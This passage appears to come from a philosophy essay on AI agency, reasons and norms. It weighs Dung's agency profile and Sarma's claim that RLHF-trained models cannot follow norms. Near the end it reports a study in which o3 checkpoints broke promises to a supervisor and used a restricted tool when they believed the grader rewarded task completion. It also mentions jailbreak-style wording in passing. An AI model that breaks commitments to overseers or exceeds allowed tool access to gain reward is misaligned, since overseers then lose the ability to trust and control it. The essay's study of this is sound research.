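People can also treat something as a reason. A driver who slows down because the road is icy treats the ice as a reason to slow down, and would speed up again if it turned out to be a wet patch. In *The Myth of Egoism*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) uses logic to show that this involves more than conforming to a rule. Someone might believe that today is Tuesday, that the library is closed on Tuesdays and that the library is closed today, without connecting the three. These beliefs conform to the rules of logic, but the person is following those rules only if they infer the third belief from the first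 two.

If the woodpecker is a model case, goal-directedness can't require treating something as a reason, since a woodpecker presumably never considers whether hunger is a good reason to hunt. But being open to judgement is not enough, because hearts are open to judgement and don't pursue goals. Self-regulation fits the woodpecker better, though the motorised camera mount also regulates itself. "Agency" is a looser word, and many philosophers reserve it for those who act for reasons.

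### Acting for reasons

Butlin's earlier work tied goals to a particular kind of learning. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead using a model of their environment act for reasons.

The robot that learned to fetch a key before opening a chest had no such model. It stored only its estimates of future reward, about 9 for picking up the key and 1 for taking the coin. If someone empties the chest, the robot will keep fetching the key until repeated failures have lowered the key's estimate enough, which takes six trips at the learning rate used before. A robot with a model stores separately that the key opens the chest and that the chest holds a reward of 10. Once its model records that the chest is empty, it can work out that fetching the key will earn nothing and take the coin at once. Butlin would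 say that the second robot acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on them.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that this amounts only to calculating the value of possible outcomes. Your brain does something similar when you reach for a cup, predicting where each movement will take your hand. You can't reflect on those predictions, and they don't seem to be your reasons for anything. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different goals and revise in light of evidence, and if it can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether meeting less than this would be enough.

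The comparison with the brain is not entirely fair to the robot, because the robot's calculation settles what the whole robot does, whereas your brain's predictions help carry out something you have already decided to do. Still, the robot cannot ask whether the contents of the chest are worth having. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* draws a distinction that fits this case, between actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable and actions done for reasons. AI researchers sometimes use "for reasons" more loosely than either Butlin or Dung. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, for example, doing things for reasons means adapting to changed consequences.

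Language models can at least produce the words of reflection. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that they already respond to reasons to some extent. Its standard requires only a mechanism that would, in at least some other situation, recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. An agent that stops using a command when it learns that the command deletes files seems to meet this standard. The paper also argues that a model must track its users' reasons to help them, and suggests that it could then respond to its own. But a detective can work out why a burglar chose a particular house without having any reason to break in, so tracking users' reasons does not show that a model has reasons of its own.

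Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes the opposite view. He argues that we can judge a model's outputs by norms, but that reasons don't guide them, because the model only maps inputs to probabilities learned from data. This argument is insufficient, since a complete physical description of a brain would not mention reasons either. Keshet also argues that a model does not own its outputs as commitments. This is harder to dismiss, because a model may defend a claim in one conversation and deny it in the next.

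### Dung's profile

For Dung, acting for reasons is one of five dimensions of agency and not a condition for being an agent at all. The only such condition is minimal goal-directedness, which he understands much as Dennett does. Dung does not discuss thermostats, and he was writing about chatbots that could only produce text. His criteria would plausibly give these results for a thermostat and for a present-day agent that repairs software:

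| Dimension | What counts toward it | Thermostat | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking a state in many situations; at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes | Minimal at most | High on many tasks, with some habits |
| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted; relying on learning more than built-in knowledge | Starts by itself but learns nothing | Usually waits for a task, but has learned most of what it knows |
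| Direct impact on the world | Changing things without a person's help or supervision | High | Lower, if an engineer supervises it |
| Long-term planning | A learned sensitivity to what an action makes possible later | None | Considerable |
| Acting for reasons | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | None | Disputed |

The thermostat's score for direct impact is surprising, but the device does change the temperature of a real room without supervision. According to Dung, one system has more agency than another overall if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, we can't say that the supervised software agent has more agency than the thermostat. This shows that unsupervised impact is a poor guide to how well something pursues a goal, but it isn't a serious objection to Dung's account, because he prefers profiles to overall rankings.

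The scores for autonomy are harder to interpret. Dung judged that ChatGPT lacked even minimal autonomy because it did nothing until someone prompted it. By this criterion, a timer that started the software agent every morning would seem to make it more autonomous without changing how it works. At the higher level, Dung looks for the capacity to develop goals that the designer did not intentionally supply. The designer's intentions therefore help determine which of an artefact's goals count as new, even though Dung describes his account as neutral about origins and either evolution or engineering could produce a high score.

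### Does optimisation rule out responding to norms?

A system could do well on the first four dimensions without treating anything as a reason. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that such a system is a sophisticated instrument rather than an agent, and that this is true of every language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers more highly.

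Sarma sets two requirements for being governed by norms:

- Incommensurability: the system treats some boundaries as fixed, and does not trade them for any amount of something else.
- "Apophatic responsiveness": the system stops when it is about to cross such a boundary, because it detects the violation and not because stopping has a higher expected reward.

Sarma argues that the detection must not depend on reasoning. Otherwise, a system whose reasoning had gone wrong would have to use that same reasoning to find out, and adding another monitor would raise the same problem again. Sarma compares the mechanism to the pain that makes someone pull a hand away from a hot stove.

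Sarma argues that this kind of training makes both requirements impossible to meet. A reward model combines accuracy, politeness, safety and every other value into one number, so a large enough gain in one can always make up for a loss in another. If accuracy contributes 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Because the system always produces the highest-scoring output, it never stops on the grounds that continuing is forbidden. Sarma concludes that no variant of the training can help, since teaching a model to refuse only lowers the score of certain answers.

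This conclusion doesn't follow from how developers train these systems. Reward shapes the weights during training, but the trained model usually runs without it. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, a language model's policy consists of the probabilities it assigns to each possible next fragment of text. A program then picks a fragment, and some programs always pick the most probable one. This maximises probability, but the most probable answer need not be the one the reward model would score highest.

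Nor does the training usually aim at reward alone. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an objective with an added term, which penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the earlier model gave two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. If the penalty has the standard form and a weight of 1, the ideal policy gives the better answer with probability

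e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73

So even a perfectly trained model would give the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time.

The best reply to Sarma draws on Sarma's own account of human beings. Natural selection, like training, favours traits by a single measure, in this case reproductive success. Yet Sarma accepts that it produced creatures that act on particular adaptations instead of calculating their fitness, and that some of these adaptations let people override their impulses. If selection by one measure can produce a mechanism that stops an action whatever the reward, it is unclear why training by one number could not. A network penalised for opening private files might learn to stop whenever it detects one. Training may also fail to produce such a firm rule. Clever wording can often get a model to do what it normally refuses to do, which suggests that many learned boundaries are weak, but the weakness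 of particular models does not show that optimisation in general cannot produce firm ones.

Sarma could respond that every step a trained network takes still maximises something. That is true only in the trivial sense in which McGregor and colleagues can find a goal for any system, and people maximise something in that sense too. Sarma answers theories that describe all human behaviour as optimisation by saying that they show only how flexible the language of optimisation is. That language is just as flexible when we apply it to machines.

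The requirements are also doubtful. Many heaters contain a fuse that cuts the power above a certain temperature, whatever the thermostat's setting. The fuse does not reason or make trade-offs, so it seems to satisfy both requirements, which Sarma considers jointly sufficient. Sarma could object that the fuse detects heat and not the violation of a norm, but would then need to explain what makes detection normative. Conversely, a woman who breaks a promise to visit a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital may still treat the promise as a reason, but let something else outweigh it.

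Researchers can test whether a model pursues reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the system that grades the model rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

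According to Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), which summarises the same study, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version behaves much as Sarma would predict, since it breaks its promise far more often when it expects a reward for doing so. But the same kind of training produced both versions, and the grader's supposed preferences had far less influence on the earlier one. The variety of training tasks may also matter, since a toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied tasks favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning.

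### Does having an end commit an agent to the means?

Sarma's norms limit what a system may do in pursuit of its goals, whereas Korsgaard, following Immanuel Kant, finds a norm in the pursuit itself. In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), she distinguishes willing an end from wanting it. Someone who merely likes the idea of being healthy is not committed to exercising. Willing an end means setting yourself to bring it about, which already involves setting yourself to take the means. If all goals worked like this, even a definition of a goal that mentioned only policies and utility functions would imply a norm.

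But Korsgaard also holds that a principle can't be a norm unless people can violate it. Suppose we count people as having an end only if they take the means whenever they know what the means are. Then nobody with an end could knowingly fail to take the means, and the principle of taking the means to our ends would only describe how such people behave. She points out that even if we discovered that people reliably cry and stamp their feet when criticised, that would not make doing so a requirement of reason. She compares the principles of reason to grammar. Speaking English means being guided by its grammar, but speakers still make mistakes.

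Formal definitions of goals usually link ends and means descriptively. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that sometimes passes up the cheese simply scores lower for that goal. If a thermostat leaves the heating off in a cold room, we conclude that it is broken or that we were wrong about its goal, not that it is irrational. We may still say that it should have turned the heating on, but this "should" comes from its dial or its users, not from the principle about means and ends.

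For a person, failing to take the means can be a failure of a different kind. Korsgaard contrasts it with a factual mistake, such as drinking vinegar in the belief that it is vodka, which makes sense given that belief. But someone who has resolved to save a tooth, knows that only a dentist can do it, and still doesn't go has violated the principle of taking the means to one's ends. People can hide such failures from themselves, as Korsgaard's addict does when he tells himself that taking the drug is good for him just this once. The norm still applies to him because he is the sort of agent that can be guided by it. To the extent that a woodpecker hunts by instinct, it is probably not that sort of agent, and any standard for its hunting has to come from elsewhere, such as selection, survival or benefit.

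Philosophers disagree about what else this norm involves. Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, that nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless some ends were themselves required. Wallace (2001) replies in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* that people can commit themselves to an end without endorsing it. Procrastinators, for example, can be ingenious at avoiding a task they think they ought to be doing, and Wallace regards this "cleverness" as a form of rationality about means. If he is right, the norm could apply to an agent whose goal benefits nobody and does not seem good even to the agent, so it would not support Bedau's value diagnosis.

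Some language model agents may be capable of violating the principle. In Everitt and colleagues' tower-building task, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again but didn't. If its end was to build the tallest tower and the sentence expressed a view about how to do so, it failed by its own standards. But it may have been aiming to finish quickly, or the sentence may not have influenced what it did next. Researchers could insert similar remarks into a model's reasoning and count how many measurements follow. They would have little reason to think that the remarks guide the model if they never made a difference. If the remarks usually led to more measurements, the exceptions would look more like lapses.
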